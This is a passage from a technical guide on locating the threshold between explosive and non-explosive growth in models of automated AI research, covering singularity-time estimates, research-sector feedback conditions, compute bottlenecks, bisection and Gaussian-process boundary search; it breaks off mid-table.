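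The formula produces a date even when there is no singularity. For dA/dt = gA log A, starting from A₀ = e, it predicts a blow-up at 12.1 months from the first three doublings and at 23.7 months from the 18th, 19th and 20th. The predicted date keeps getting later because each gap between doublings shrinks by a smaller proportion than the one before. In the example model, by contrast, every set of three doublings gives the same date. A researcher should therefore calculate T* at several levels and treat a date that keeps getting later as a warning that there may be no singularity.

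A singularity is harder to locate when growth is only slightly faster than exponential. If dA/dt = kA(log A)², the remaining time is 1/(k log A), but a power-law estimate based on the growth rate and exponent measured when the run stops gives exactly half of that, no matter how late it stops. With k = 1, A has to reach about 10^43 before the remaining time is below 0.01 units. Getting it below 0.001 units would take A past the largest double-precision number, so the program has to store log A instead.

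Hoel and Meo also tested this kind of equation. Hirota and Ozawa's method, paired with a fifth-order solver, had been the most accurate on their simpler problems, but here its error no longer fell in the same way, probably because the method assumes a power law near the blow-up. Hoel and Meo's own method stayed accurate but needed more computation.

For some systems, a computer-assisted proof can establish a blow-up with certainty. *Numerical validation of blow-up solutions of ordinary differential equations* (Takayasu, Matsue and colleagues, 2016) combines a change of coordinates that moves infinity to a finite point with interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors. The method proves that a solution blows up and gives an interval that contains the blow-up date. Mapping a boundary usually doesn't require this level of proof, but a proof could settle a few disputed runs.

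### An output that changes sign at the threshold

The blow-up time is a poor output for locating the boundary. In the example model, it grows without limit as r falls towards 1 and is infinite when r is 1 or below. About half of the runs near the boundary therefore have no finite blow-up time, and in the other half it changes sharply with small changes in r.

The reciprocal of the singularity time, 1/T*, is finite everywhere but has a kink at the threshold r = 1. Above the threshold it equals gβ(r − 1), and below it is zero, so runs at r = 0.5 and r = 0.99 give the same output even though the second is much closer to the boundary. A smooth curve fitted to these values rounds off the kink, which marks the boundary the researcher is trying to locate.

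The formula for T* contains the missing information if its sign is kept. At r = 0.9, 1/(εg) is −64 months, the date at which A would have been zero if the equation had also held in the past. The product εg increases smoothly through zero as r rises past 1.

A better output still is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to A, which the sustained-acceleration rule already uses. It does not depend on the initial growth rate:

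η = d ln g_A / d ln A

In the basic model it equals ε, so it is 0 at the threshold and −0.101 at r = 0.9. It also equals minus the slope of 1/g_A against time, in any model where A is growing. Two growth rates and the levels at which they occurred are enough to estimate it:

η ≈ ln(g₂/g₁) / ln(A₂/A₁)

Milestone dates work as well. In the example model each doubling takes 0.763 times as long as the last, and −log₂(0.763) is 0.39.

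Because η changes sign at the boundary, a run at r = 0.9 helps locate the boundary almost as much as a run at 1.1, and a surrogate can interpolate between them. The size of η also indicates how far away the boundary is. Even the crude Euler run with one-month steps gives an elasticity of the right sign, although its values, 0.36 at the start and about 0.30 by month 16, are too low.

The elasticity η can be misleading when it changes during a run. In Forethought's model with a ceiling, it starts positive and turns negative as r declines. In the model with a deployment delay, it is positive above the threshold but falls towards zero as 1/log A, so its values are not comparable between runs that stopped at different levels of A. Recording η at the same milestones in every run solves this problem. In Tadepalli's model, the long-run elasticity depends on the smaller of two ratios and has a kink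 where they are equal, so separate elasticities for efficiency and capability are worth recording.

### What to record for each run

The table shows selected entries from three runs of the example model, with β and g unchanged. Each run stops when A reaches a trillion (10^12) times its starting level or after 120 months.

| Entry | r = 1.386 | r = 1.02 | r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for stopping | Level reached | Horizon reached | Horizon reached |
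| Stopping date (months) | 16.65 | 120 | 120 |
| Power of ten reached by A/A₀ | 12 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Date of tenfold growth | 9.9 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Date of thousandfold growth | 15.5 | 41.9 | 64.9 |
| Date of millionfold growth | 16.6 | 78.3 | Not reached |
| Final growth rate relative to the first | 48,000 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Elasticity η | 0.390 | 0.020 | −0.101 |
| Estimated T* (months) | 16.65 | 321 | None |
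| Part of T* that is extrapolated | 15 minutes | 201 months | None |

Each run's record should keep the reason for stopping separate from the regime label. A reason such as "level reached" describes what the program did, and the labelling rule then determines whether the run counts as explosive. If both are recorded, the researcher can apply a different rule later without running the model again. Solver failures need their own category and the original error message, since an overflow, a step-size failure and a programming error have different causes.

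The extrapolated part of T* shows how much the estimate relies on the power law. The middle run's 321 months is correct because the example model follows a power law exactly. In a larger model, the 201 extrapolated months would be a guess.

### What happens when failed runs disappear

Many scripts discard runs that end in an overflow or an undefined number before calculating any statistics. In a study of growth regimes, those are mostly the explosive runs. With Li and colleagues' illustrative prior for r and a ten-year horizon, dropping every run that diverges within the horizon removes 69% of the sample. Only 18% of the remaining runs have r above 1, all of them close to the threshold. Explosions would seem rare or absent, even though about three quarters of the original draws were explosive.

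Making more runs doesn't reduce the bias, because the script discards the same share of them. Limits on computing time can bias the sample in the opposite direction. If simulating more months takes more computing time, runs that reach the horizon are the most likely to exceed the limit, and most of those are not explosive.

Missing results harm an adaptive design more than a fixed grid because they also affect where it samples next. If the program ignores a failed run, those parameter values still look unexplored, and it may choose them again. If it replaces the failure with a very large number, the fitted surface has an artificial jump whose position depends on the horizon and the number format. Recording why the run stopped and the elasticity at the last milestone it reached avoids both problems. Even a run that crashed after three doublings has enough data to estimate η.

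## Finding the threshold by algebra and by bisection

One line of algebra gives the example model's threshold, r = 1, without running the model. Some larger models also have exact thresholds, including networks of research sectors that speed each other up and models where research uses both computing power and labour. When the algebra gets too hard, bisection is the next method to try, because each run halves the remaining range and only has to be labelled with its growth regime.

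### Several research sectors at once

AI can improve chips as well as software, and better chips then run more artificial researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, model such loops as a network of research sectors and derive the condition under which growth becomes explosive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition as

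ρ(M) > 1, where Mᵢⱼ = d log(dXᵢ/dt) / d log Xⱼ

Xᵢ is the level of technology in sector i. Mᵢⱼ is the percentage by which progress in sector i speeds up when Xⱼ is 1% higher. ρ(M), the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix M, measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops.

The critical value is 1 because of how growth rates change. If gᵢ is the growth rate of sector i, then

d log gᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ gⱼ − gᵢ

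The sum is the boost from progress in all sectors. The last term is there because a sector that has grown by 1% needs 1% more absolute progress to keep the same percentage rate. With one sector, as in the example model, M is the number 1 + ε, and the condition becomes ε > 0.

Now take two sectors, software A and hardware quality Q, meaning computation per dollar. Give each its own λ and β, with subscripts s and h. Suppose that AI does all the research in both, that spending on chips is constant and that better chips are available immediately. Research effort in each sector is then proportional to AQ, and the matrix is:

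| | 1% more software | 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | 1 + λₛ − βₛ | λₛ |
| Speed of hardware progress | λₕ | 1 + λₕ − βₕ |

The dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1 if M minus the identity matrix has a positive eigenvalue. The determinant of that difference is

(λₛ − βₛ)(λₕ − βₕ) − λₛλₕ = βₛβₕ(1 − rₛ − rₕ)

If rₛ + rₕ is above 1, the determinant is negative, so one of the two eigenvalues is positive and growth is explosive. If the sum is below 1, both eigenvalues are negative. The boundary is therefore the line rₛ + rₕ = 1. The software ratio estimated from computer chess, 0.83, is too low for an explosion by itself, but adding hardware with a ratio above 0.17 brings the sum above 1.

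Partial automation moves this line. Suppose that AI does a share f of the research tasks in a sector, humans do the rest, and effort is a Cobb-Douglas function of the two. Effort is then proportional to (AQ)^f, and the same calculation gives

fₛrₛ + fₕrₕ > 1

With software alone and the example's r of 1.386, growth is explosive once AI does more than 72% of the research tasks. The central estimates of r in the Chan paper, 1.2 to 1.9, put that threshold between 53% and 83%. If hardware research had a ratio of 2, automating 5% of it would lower the software threshold from 72% to 65%, and automating 20% would lower it to 43%.

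In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years from fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere. The condition doesn't specify timing, and hardware progress could be slow because chip improvements depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. The Cobb-Douglas assumption also favors explosive growth. If the remaining human tasks are harder to substitute for, they eventually hold back everything else, and a fixed share of automation isn't enough. Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth survives such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, but the Chan paper points out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

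Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In Cunningham and colleagues' version for AI, the condition is that three terms sum to more than 1. The first is the software loop, the second runs from AI capabilities to output and then to training compute and data, and the third runs from output to the computing power used for research. Estimating the sum requires five more elasticities than estimating the software loop alone. "Output" can mean GDP or the revenue of a single AI company, and for a company the loop is already running.

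For software alone, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as the product of r, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to software efficiency. The example model sets the last two to 1. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reported speed-ups among AI engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, below the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and think the return has been rising.

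All these conditions use elasticities measured at one moment, and they can stop holding later. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process whose total compute is the sum of two necessary steps, only one of which AI improves. If both steps use the same amount of compute at the start, even an infinite improvement in one can only double overall efficiency. A pure power law has constant elasticities, so one calculation determines its regime. For any other model, a researcher also has to know the elasticities at very high levels of software, as with Ord's blow-up condition.

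### When research needs compute as well as labour

The network condition assumes that more artificial researchers can always do more research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, make this an open question by writing software progress as

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, θ is a constant, and φ is 1 − β in the notation of the earlier sections. F combines the two inputs:

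F(K, L) = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ measures the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1, F is the Cobb-Douglas function K^γ L^(1−γ).

If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed K limits F however large L becomes. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, adding researchers from a starting point of K = L at most doubles F. A bounded F can't sustain an explosion, so growth is explosive only if software improvements can sustain it by themselves, by making further improvements easier, which requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

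If σ is above 1, labour can fully make up for missing compute, and the condition is φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to r > 1, as before. The critical φ jumps at σ = 1. When λ = 1, it is 1 for σ below 1 and 0 for σ above 1.

Simulations can be very misleading close to this step. In the example model with equal weights on compute and labour and σ = 1.1, the formula gives r = 1.386, which is in the explosive regime. But labour accounts for only half of the effort at the start, and the growth rate falls until labour's share reaches 1/r, or 72%. That takes 18 years, so a ten-year simulation would show only slowing growth. Over those 18 years, software improves about 35,000-fold and growth slows to a fifth of its initial rate.

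Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Here σ measures how strongly a cost-minimising company raises its compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The 27 company-years of data gave σ = 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour looked like good substitutes.

The alternative specification replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Each experiment therefore takes more compute as models grow. The same data gave σ = −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which the inputs would be perfect complements.

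Neither number is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Because the second regression also controls for training compute, its σ in effect measures how headcount responded to prices, and headcount includes staff who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

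Tom Davidson, an author of the network paper, replied that better software stretches the computing power for experiments too. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs to F then grow with A, and since doubling both inputs doubles F,

F(AK, AL) = A · F(K, L)

so dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+λ), whatever the value of σ. Davidson's version sets λ to 1, so φ above 0 is enough for an explosion. For other values of λ the condition is φ > 1 − λ. The example model has φ = −0.01 and λ = 1.40, so it fails the simplified test but satisfies the general one.

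| Elasticity of substitution | Explosive if only labour grows with software | Explosive if experiments grow too |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 (never, if ideas get harder to find) | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 | r > 1/(1 − γ) | r > 1 |
| σ above 1 | r > 1 | r > 1 |

The two authors accepted the point for their first specification. It also affects their estimate of σ, because compute was getting cheaper faster than chip prices suggested. When they assumed that software efficiency doubles every eight months, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10).

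The reply is weaker against the second specification. If software reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same factor, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson answers that developers could stop scaling up for a while and train models of a fixed capability on less and less compute. It is also unclear whether the two kinds of efficiency improve together, since experiments are mostly training and artificial researchers mostly use inference.

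If each kind of efficiency has its own returns ratio, the boundary has a corner. With σ below 1, the slower kind holds back the other, so an explosion needs both ratios above 1 (leaving aside φ above 1). The explosive regime is then a quadrant with its corner at (1, 1), as in Tadepalli's model. With σ above 1, one ratio above 1 is enough, so the non-explosive regime is the quadrant where both ratios are below 1, with the same corner.

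According to the Chan paper, the limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. A study of this boundary should therefore include values of σ on both sides of 1 and state which inputs grow with software, because that choice matters more than the exact value of r.

### When improvements arrive at random

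Li and colleagues prove that the random timing of improvements in their model leaves the threshold at r = 1. An explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the distribution of improvement sizes (Theorem 3.1). In the example model, if each improvement raises software by 10%, the average wait for the next one is 3.6% shorter than the last, so infinitely many improvements happen in a finite time. If r is 1 or less, the waits don't shrink, and infinitely many improvements can't happen in a finite time.

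The proof assumes that improvement sizes are positive, independent draws from one distribution, and that waiting times are exponential, with a rate that is a power of the current software level A. It doesn't cover setbacks, returns that change over time, or improvements that depend on each other. Li and colleagues also allow rates that don't follow a power law when all improvements are the same size. In that case, an explosion occurs exactly when the corresponding smooth equation diverges, provided the rate only rises or only falls with A.

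### Bisection

Bisection starts with two parameter values whose labels differ, for example a low r labeled non-explosive and a high r labeled explosive. The next run uses their midpoint, which then replaces the end with the same label. This halves the interval that contains the threshold. The researcher repeats these steps until the interval is narrow enough.

The range from 0.727 to 2.094 is 1.367 wide. After n runs the bracket has a width of 1.367/2ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 at the eighth run. An even grid with that spacing takes about 137 runs. Labelling the two ends adds two runs if their regimes are not already known. In the example model the search goes like this:

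| Run | r | Blow-up time (months) | Label | Remaining bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.411 | 15.7 | Explosive | 0.727 to 1.411 |
| 2 | 1.069 | 93.5 | Explosive | 0.727 to 1.069 |
| 3 | 0.898 | None | Not explosive | 0.898 to 1.069 |
| 4 | 0.983 | None | Not explosive | 0.983 to 1.069 |
| 5 | 1.026 | 247 | Explosive | 0.983 to 1.026 |
| 6 | 1.005 | 1,376 | Explosive | 0.983 to 1.005 |
| 7 | 0.994 | None | Not explosive | 0.994 to 1.005 |
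| 8 | 0.999 | None | Not explosive | 0.999 to 1.005 |

Three or four more runs add another decimal place.

The researcher needs even fewer runs if the program records a number that changes sign at the boundary. In the previous section's runs, the elasticity η was 0.390 at r = 1.386 and −0.101 at r = 0.90, and a straight line between those two points crosses zero at r = 1.000. Two runs are enough here because η is linear in r. In a model where η is not linear in r, the researcher can run the model at the estimated crossing and draw a new line, while keeping a bracket around the boundary as a safeguard.

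Bisection makes poor use of parallel computers because each run depends on the result of the previous one. Seven machines can instead test seven evenly spaced values at once, which cuts the bracket to an eighth of its width. Three such rounds reach a width of 0.003. This takes 21 runs instead of eight but finishes in the time of three, which is worthwhile if each run takes a day.

### Where bisection fails

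Bisection finds only one crossing even when there are several, and it can't start if both ends of the range have the same label. Suppose a developer splits a fixed stock of chips between experiments and artificial researchers, effort is a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, and better software makes the chips in both uses more productive. With the example's exponents, and with the model scaled so that an even split gives the usual blow-up at 16.7 months, the model diverges within three years only if experiments get between 9% and 91% of the chips. The label is "not explosive" at both 1% and 99%, so a researcher who tested only those ends would conclude that there is no boundary. A coarse scan of about ten runs would find this regime, but it would miss one narrow enough to fit between two neighbouring runs.

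Ordinary bisection never returns to a range it has ruled out, so it can't recover from a wrong label. If the first run in the table were wrongly labelled "not explosive", the search would move to the range above 1.411, where every later run is explosive, and the bracket would shrink towards 1.411. A long series of identical labels at the end of a search is therefore a reason to repeat the run at the end of the bracket that hasn't moved. Errors caused by a short horizon are harder to notice. With a ten-year horizon, runs 5 and 6 in the table would both get the wrong label, and the search would close in on 1.054 with an ordinary-looking mixture of labels. Labelling by the sign of η avoids these errors in a model close to a power law.

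The threshold in Li and colleagues' model is exactly r = 1, but the date of the explosion is random, so a label based on whether a run explodes by a given date is random too. If each improvement doubles software and the initial growth rate is the one in the example, the chance that a run diverges within ten years rises from about 5% at r = 1.044 to about 95% at r = 1.070. The researcher therefore has to define the boundary before searching for it, for instance as the value of r at which half of the runs diverge within the horizon.

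Repeating each run and taking the majority label reduces labeling errors but requires many more runs. If a single label is right 80% of the time, an eight-step search needs 15 runs per step to keep the chance of any error below 4%. That is 120 runs, nearly as many as the grid.

Probabilistic bisection uses fewer runs. It starts with a probability distribution for the position of the threshold, runs the model at the median, and shifts weight to the side that the label indicates. If labels are right 80% of the time, an "explosive" result at 1.411 raises the probability that the threshold lies below 1.411 from 50% to 80%. The next run is then at 1.154, instead of at 1.069 as in ordinary bisection. If the label was wrong, later runs shift the weight back. A label with 80% accuracy carries 28% of the information in a perfect one, so even an ideal method needs about 26 runs on average to narrow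 the range by a factor of 137. Assuming a constant 80% is optimistic, however, because accuracy falls towards 50% near the threshold.

Using the same random draws for every value of r can remove the problem. In Li and colleagues' model, a higher r then shortens every wait, so each simulated history changes its label exactly once as r rises. Ordinary bisection finds each history's threshold in eight runs. Twenty sets of draws take 160 runs and give twenty thresholds, whose median and spread describe the random boundary. In a larger program, this works only if changing r doesn't alter the order in which the program uses its random numbers.

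### Two or more parameters

With two unknown parameters, the boundary is a curve, and the simplest way to find it is to bisect along parallel lines. For λ and β, a researcher could choose ten values of β and bisect over λ for each. At eight runs per value of β, this takes 80 runs, compared with 1,370 for a grid with the same precision in λ.

Neighbouring lines usually cross the boundary at similar places, so earlier crossings can guide the search on the next line. To trace the boundary, the researcher predicts each point from the last two and runs the model 0.005 to either side of the prediction. If the labels differ, the boundary lies in a bracket 0.01 wide, which bisection would need seven or eight runs to reach. If the labels agree, the researcher moves outwards in steps that double in length until the label changes, and then bisects. In the example model the boundary is the straight line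 λ = β, so the predictions are good and ten points can take as few as 32 runs.

Corners in the boundary cause problems for both methods. If an explosion requires both efficiency ratios to be above 1, a line that holds the first ratio at 1.1 crosses the boundary where the second equals 1, but a line that holds the first at 0.9 never crosses it. Parallel lines therefore locate one edge precisely and the other only to within their spacing. Bisecting in both directions solves this, as does bisecting along rays that fan out from a point inside the explosive regime, such as (2, 2). Tracing also misses any separate explosive region, because it follows only the piece of boundary on which it started.

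Bisection saves runs along only one parameter, so each further parameter multiplies the number of runs. With ten values for each of the other parameters, three parameters take 800 runs and four take 8,000. Tracing reduces these numbers by a constant factor, but they still grow tenfold with each added parameter. Surrogate-based designs, which use every run to predict the label across the whole parameter space, start to become worthwhile at this point.

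Algebra can remove parameters even when it can't give the whole boundary. The network model has six parameters (λ, β and the automated share f in each of two sectors), and bisecting along lines would take 800,000 runs. The condition fₛrₛ + fₕrₕ > 1 reduces all six to one number with a known threshold. Without such a formula, a few pairs of runs can test whether a suspected combination of parameters determines the label. For example, if runs with the same λ/β but different β always have the same label, the researcher can bisect over the ratio alone.

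## Choosing runs with a Gaussian process

In bisection, a run helps locate the boundary only along the line on which it lies. A Gaussian process uses every run to predict the output at every untried combination of parameters, with a standard deviation for each prediction. The predictions show roughly where the boundary is, and the standard deviations show where that estimate is still uncertain. A program can use both to choose the next run.

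The Gaussian process should model the elasticity η, which is positive on the explosive side of the boundary, zero on the boundary, and negative on the other side.

### Predictions and their uncertainty

A Gaussian process treats the model's output as one draw from a family of random functions. The kernel κ(x, x′) defines that family. It gives the covariance between the outputs at two parameter values x and x′ before anyone has run the model. Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski (2020), in *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation*, use the common squared exponential kernel:

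κ(x, x′) = s₀² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

Here s₀ is the standard deviation of the output before any runs, and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the correlation between outputs falls as their parameter values move apart. The correlation is 0.61 when the parameter values are one length-scale apart and 0.14 when they are two apart. With several parameters, the exponent is a sum of one such term per parameter, each with its own length-scale.

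Suppose the model has run at x₁ to xₙ and returned the outputs y. Let V be the matrix of covariances between those runs, v(x) the list of covariances between an untried point x and each run, τ² the variance of any random noise in the output, and I the identity matrix. Because all outputs have a joint normal distribution, the prediction μ(x) and its variance s(x)² are

μ(x) = v(x)ᵀ (V + τ²I)⁻¹ y

s(x)² = κ(x, x) − v(x)ᵀ (V + τ²I)⁻¹ v(x)

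The prediction is a weighted sum of the observed outputs, with more weight on nearby runs. The variance starts at s₀² and falls by an amount that depends on how close the runs are to the point being predicted. These formulas assume an average output of zero before any runs.

Two runs of the example model show how this works. The elasticity was −0.101 at r = 0.90 and 0.390 at r = 1.386, and the runs have no noise, so τ = 0. With s₀ = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.5, the weights at r = 1 are 0.846 and 0.215, and the prediction is

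0.846 × (−0.101) + 0.215 × 0.390 = −0.002

The true value is 0, and the standard deviation is 0.053. The table shows the same calculation at four values of r.

| r | True η | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | −0.276 | −0.219 | 0.129 |
| 1.000 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.053 |
| 1.150 | 0.152 | 0.166 | 0.082 |
| 2.094 | 1.105 | 0.239 | 0.452 |

The prediction at r = 2.094 is far too low, but its standard deviation is large, and the true value lies 1.9 standard deviations away. Far from all runs, the prediction returns to the assumed average of zero and the standard deviation to s₀.

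The kernel contains strong assumptions. The squared exponential form implies that the output has no kinks or jumps. It also implies that the output varies equally fast everywhere, because the covariance depends only on the distance between two points. The Matérn 3/2 kernel allows rougher functions:

κ(x, x′) = s₀² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ), where d = |x − x′|

*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses this kernel to estimate how often engineering systems fail, which also involves searching for a boundary.

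Researchers usually choose s₀, ℓ and τ by maximum likelihood, which means taking the values that make the observed outputs most probable.

### The sequential loop

With a surrogate in hand, the search for the boundary is a short loop:

1. Run the model at a small set of widely spaced parameter values.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all runs so far.
3. Score a large number of untried candidates with an acquisition function.
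4. Run the model at the candidate with the highest score.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget is used up or the boundary is precise enough.

*Active Learning of Computer Experiment with both Quantitative and Qualitative Inputs* (Shahrokhian, Deng and Lin, 2025) describes the same loop for finding an optimum and for predicting the output everywhere, with only the acquisition function changed. The initial runs usually come from a Latin hypercube, which divides each parameter's range into as many equal intervals as there are initial runs and samples each interval once.

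Refitting can be slow because the program has to re-estimate the kernel's parameters. To save time, Lyu and colleagues did this only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 added runs, and so on. Between re-estimates, the program can update its predictions with the old values.

### Straddle and confidence regions

The simplest acquisition function for a boundary is straddle, which Bryan, Wasserman and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning for Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, developed while comparing several ways to choose runs. For a threshold of zero it is

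straddle(x) = 1.96 s(x) − |μ(x)|

The first term favours candidates with uncertain predictions, and the second favours candidates whose predictions are close to the threshold. If the score is above zero, the 95% interval around the prediction contains the threshold, so the candidate's regime is still uncertain.

Take three candidates with illustrative values. Candidate A's prediction is 0.30 from the threshold with a standard deviation of 0.10, B's is 0.05 away with 0.08, and C's is 0.02 away with 0.01:

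A: 1.96 × 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.10

B: 1.96 × 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.11

C: 1.96 × 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.00

The next run is B. C is closer to the threshold, but its prediction is already so precise that another run there would add little.

After two runs of the example model, the straddle score is 0.10 at r = 1 and 0.65 at r = 2.094, so the third run goes to the top of the range, far from the boundary. The score there is high partly because the assumed average of zero is also the threshold, so every unexplored region looks as if it might contain the boundary. The third run returns 1.105, which moves the highest score to about r = 1.05. After a fourth run there, the surrogate's estimate of the crossing is about r = 1.001, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Bisection needed eight runs for a similar precision, but the straight line through two values of η needed only two, as would a Gaussian process with a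 linear trend as its average.

Gotovos, Casati, Hitz and Krause proposed a more formal version in 2013. It builds an interval around each prediction, μ(x) ± b s(x), and classifies a candidate as above or below the threshold if the whole interval lies on that side. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes how the method then chooses the next run, which is the unclassified candidate with the most ambiguous interval. For a single interval, the ambiguity is b s(x) − |μ(x)|, which is the straddle score with b in place of 1.96. The method keeps only the overlap of each candidate's intervals from all rounds, so a classification stays fixed once made.

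Unlike straddle, the method has a guarantee on how many samples it needs. According to *Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (2026), Gotovos and colleagues proved this guarantee and extended the method to batches of runs and to thresholds that depend on the function itself, such as half its maximum. The guarantee requires a large b. With 1,000 candidates, 50 runs and a 5% chance of error, a formula from optimisation theory gives b ≈ 6.0, which puts so much weight on the standard deviation that the runs spread out almost evenly. Lyu and colleagues report that Gotovos and colleagues found such values too cautious and used 3. At b = 3, candidate A's interval runs from 0 to 0.60 and just touches the threshold, while C's runs from −0.01 to 0.05 and contains it. At b = 1.96, both A and C are classified, although C only barely.

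### Expected improvement for contours

Straddle looks at the two ends of an interval. In 2008, Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis introduced a criterion that averages over all the values the output could take. Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016), in *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours*, explain it as follows. Define a band of half-width 1.96 s(x) around the threshold. If the output y(x) falls outside the band, the improvement from a run at x is zero, and if it falls inside, the improvement is

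(1.96 s(x))² − y(x)²

so it is largest when the output is exactly at the threshold. Nobody knows y(x) before the run, but the surrogate supplies a normal distribution for it, and the average improvement under that distribution has a closed form. With z = μ(x)/s(x), α = 1.96, u₁ = −z − α and u₂ = −z + α, it is

E[I] = s² { (α² − z² − 1)[Φ(u₂) − Φ(u₁)] + u₂φ(u₂) − u₁φ(u₁) + 2z[φ(u₂) − φ(u₁)] }

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. On the predicted boundary, where z = 0, this reduces to 2.93 s², so the most uncertain stretch of the boundary has the highest score.

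Bingham and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a simulator of volcanic flows, in which the boundary separates eruptions that bury a critical location under at least a metre of material from those that don't. They fitted the surrogate to the square root of the flow height after comparing how well it predicted left-out runs on three scales. After 32 initial runs, the criterion selected a point near the predicted boundary where the standard error was also large.

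### Criteria based on the remaining error

A surrogate also gives the probability that it puts a candidate on the wrong side of the boundary:

P(wrong) = Φ(−|μ(x)|/s(x))

Choosing the candidate with the highest such probability seems natural, but the score is 0.5 everywhere on the predicted boundary, however precise the prediction is. The entropy criterion that Cole and colleagues published in 2023 has the same weakness. With p = Φ(μ(x)/s(x)) for the probability that the output is above the threshold, it is

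−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

In 2010, Picheny and colleagues proposed a score that accounts for the size of the uncertainty by multiplying the variance by the probability density of the output at the threshold. Lyu and colleagues use a simplified form, s(x)φ(z), which they call tMSE (targeted mean squared error). The original adds a small constant to the variance because, at points where a noise-free model has already run, s is zero and the density is undefined.

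The table adds a candidate D, which lies exactly on the predicted boundary and has a standard deviation of only 0.02.

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from threshold | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Straddle | −0.10 | **0.11** | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Confidence region, b = 3 | 0.00 | **0.19** | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Contour expected improvement | 0.0023 | **0.0170** | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
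| tMSE | 0.0004 | **0.0263** | 0.0005 | 0.0080 |
| Probability of wrong side | 0.001 | 0.266 | 0.023 | **0.500** |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.11 | **0.69** |

The last two criteria rank D first, even though a run there would move the boundary by a negligible distance. Expected improvement is the most exploratory criterion in the table and ranks A, which is distant but uncertain, above D.

All of these scores describe the candidate itself. A run also reduces uncertainty around it, and stepwise uncertainty reduction, which Bect and colleagues developed in 2012, takes this into account. It asks how much total error would remain, over the whole parameter space, after a run at x′. A convenient property of Gaussian processes makes this practical: the new variance doesn't depend on what the run returns. Writing cov(x, x′) for the current covariance between the outputs at x and x′,

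s_new(x)² = s(x)² − cov(x, x′)²/(τ² + s(x′)²)

Lyu and colleagues call their version ICU, for integrated contour uncertainty. It selects the x′ that minimises the sum of

Φ(−|μ(x)|/s_new(x))

over a grid of points x, weighted by their importance. The prediction μ would change as well, but they approximate it by its current value. Their local variant, cSUR, measures the reduction only at the candidate itself. It scores zero on the predicted boundary, because the chance of error there is 0.5 before and after the run, so it places runs on either side of the boundary instead. ICU is much slower to compute than the other criteria because every candidate requires a sum over the grid. If one run of the growth model takes an hour, the extra computation hardly matters.

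### How the criteria compare

Bryan and colleagues tested their approach on confidence intervals for seven cosmological parameters and report that it cut the computation by an order of magnitude. Lyu and colleagues compared four criteria, including a straddle score with an adjustable weight, on three functions with a known boundary. They used 100 runs for one parameter, 150 for two and 1,000 for six, with four kinds of noise, and repeated each combination 100 times. They measured the share of the parameter space that was assigned to the wrong side of the boundary.

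They also varied the surrogate. The ordinary Gaussian process assumes normally distributed noise, so a single outlier can distort it. An alternative assumes Student-t noise, whose heavier tails give outliers less influence. The table shows each surrogate's lowest error across the four criteria, for two of the noise settings.

| Parameters | Noise | Ordinary | Student-t | Best criterion with Student-t |
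|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large, heavy-tailed | 3.2% | 3.2% | tMSE |
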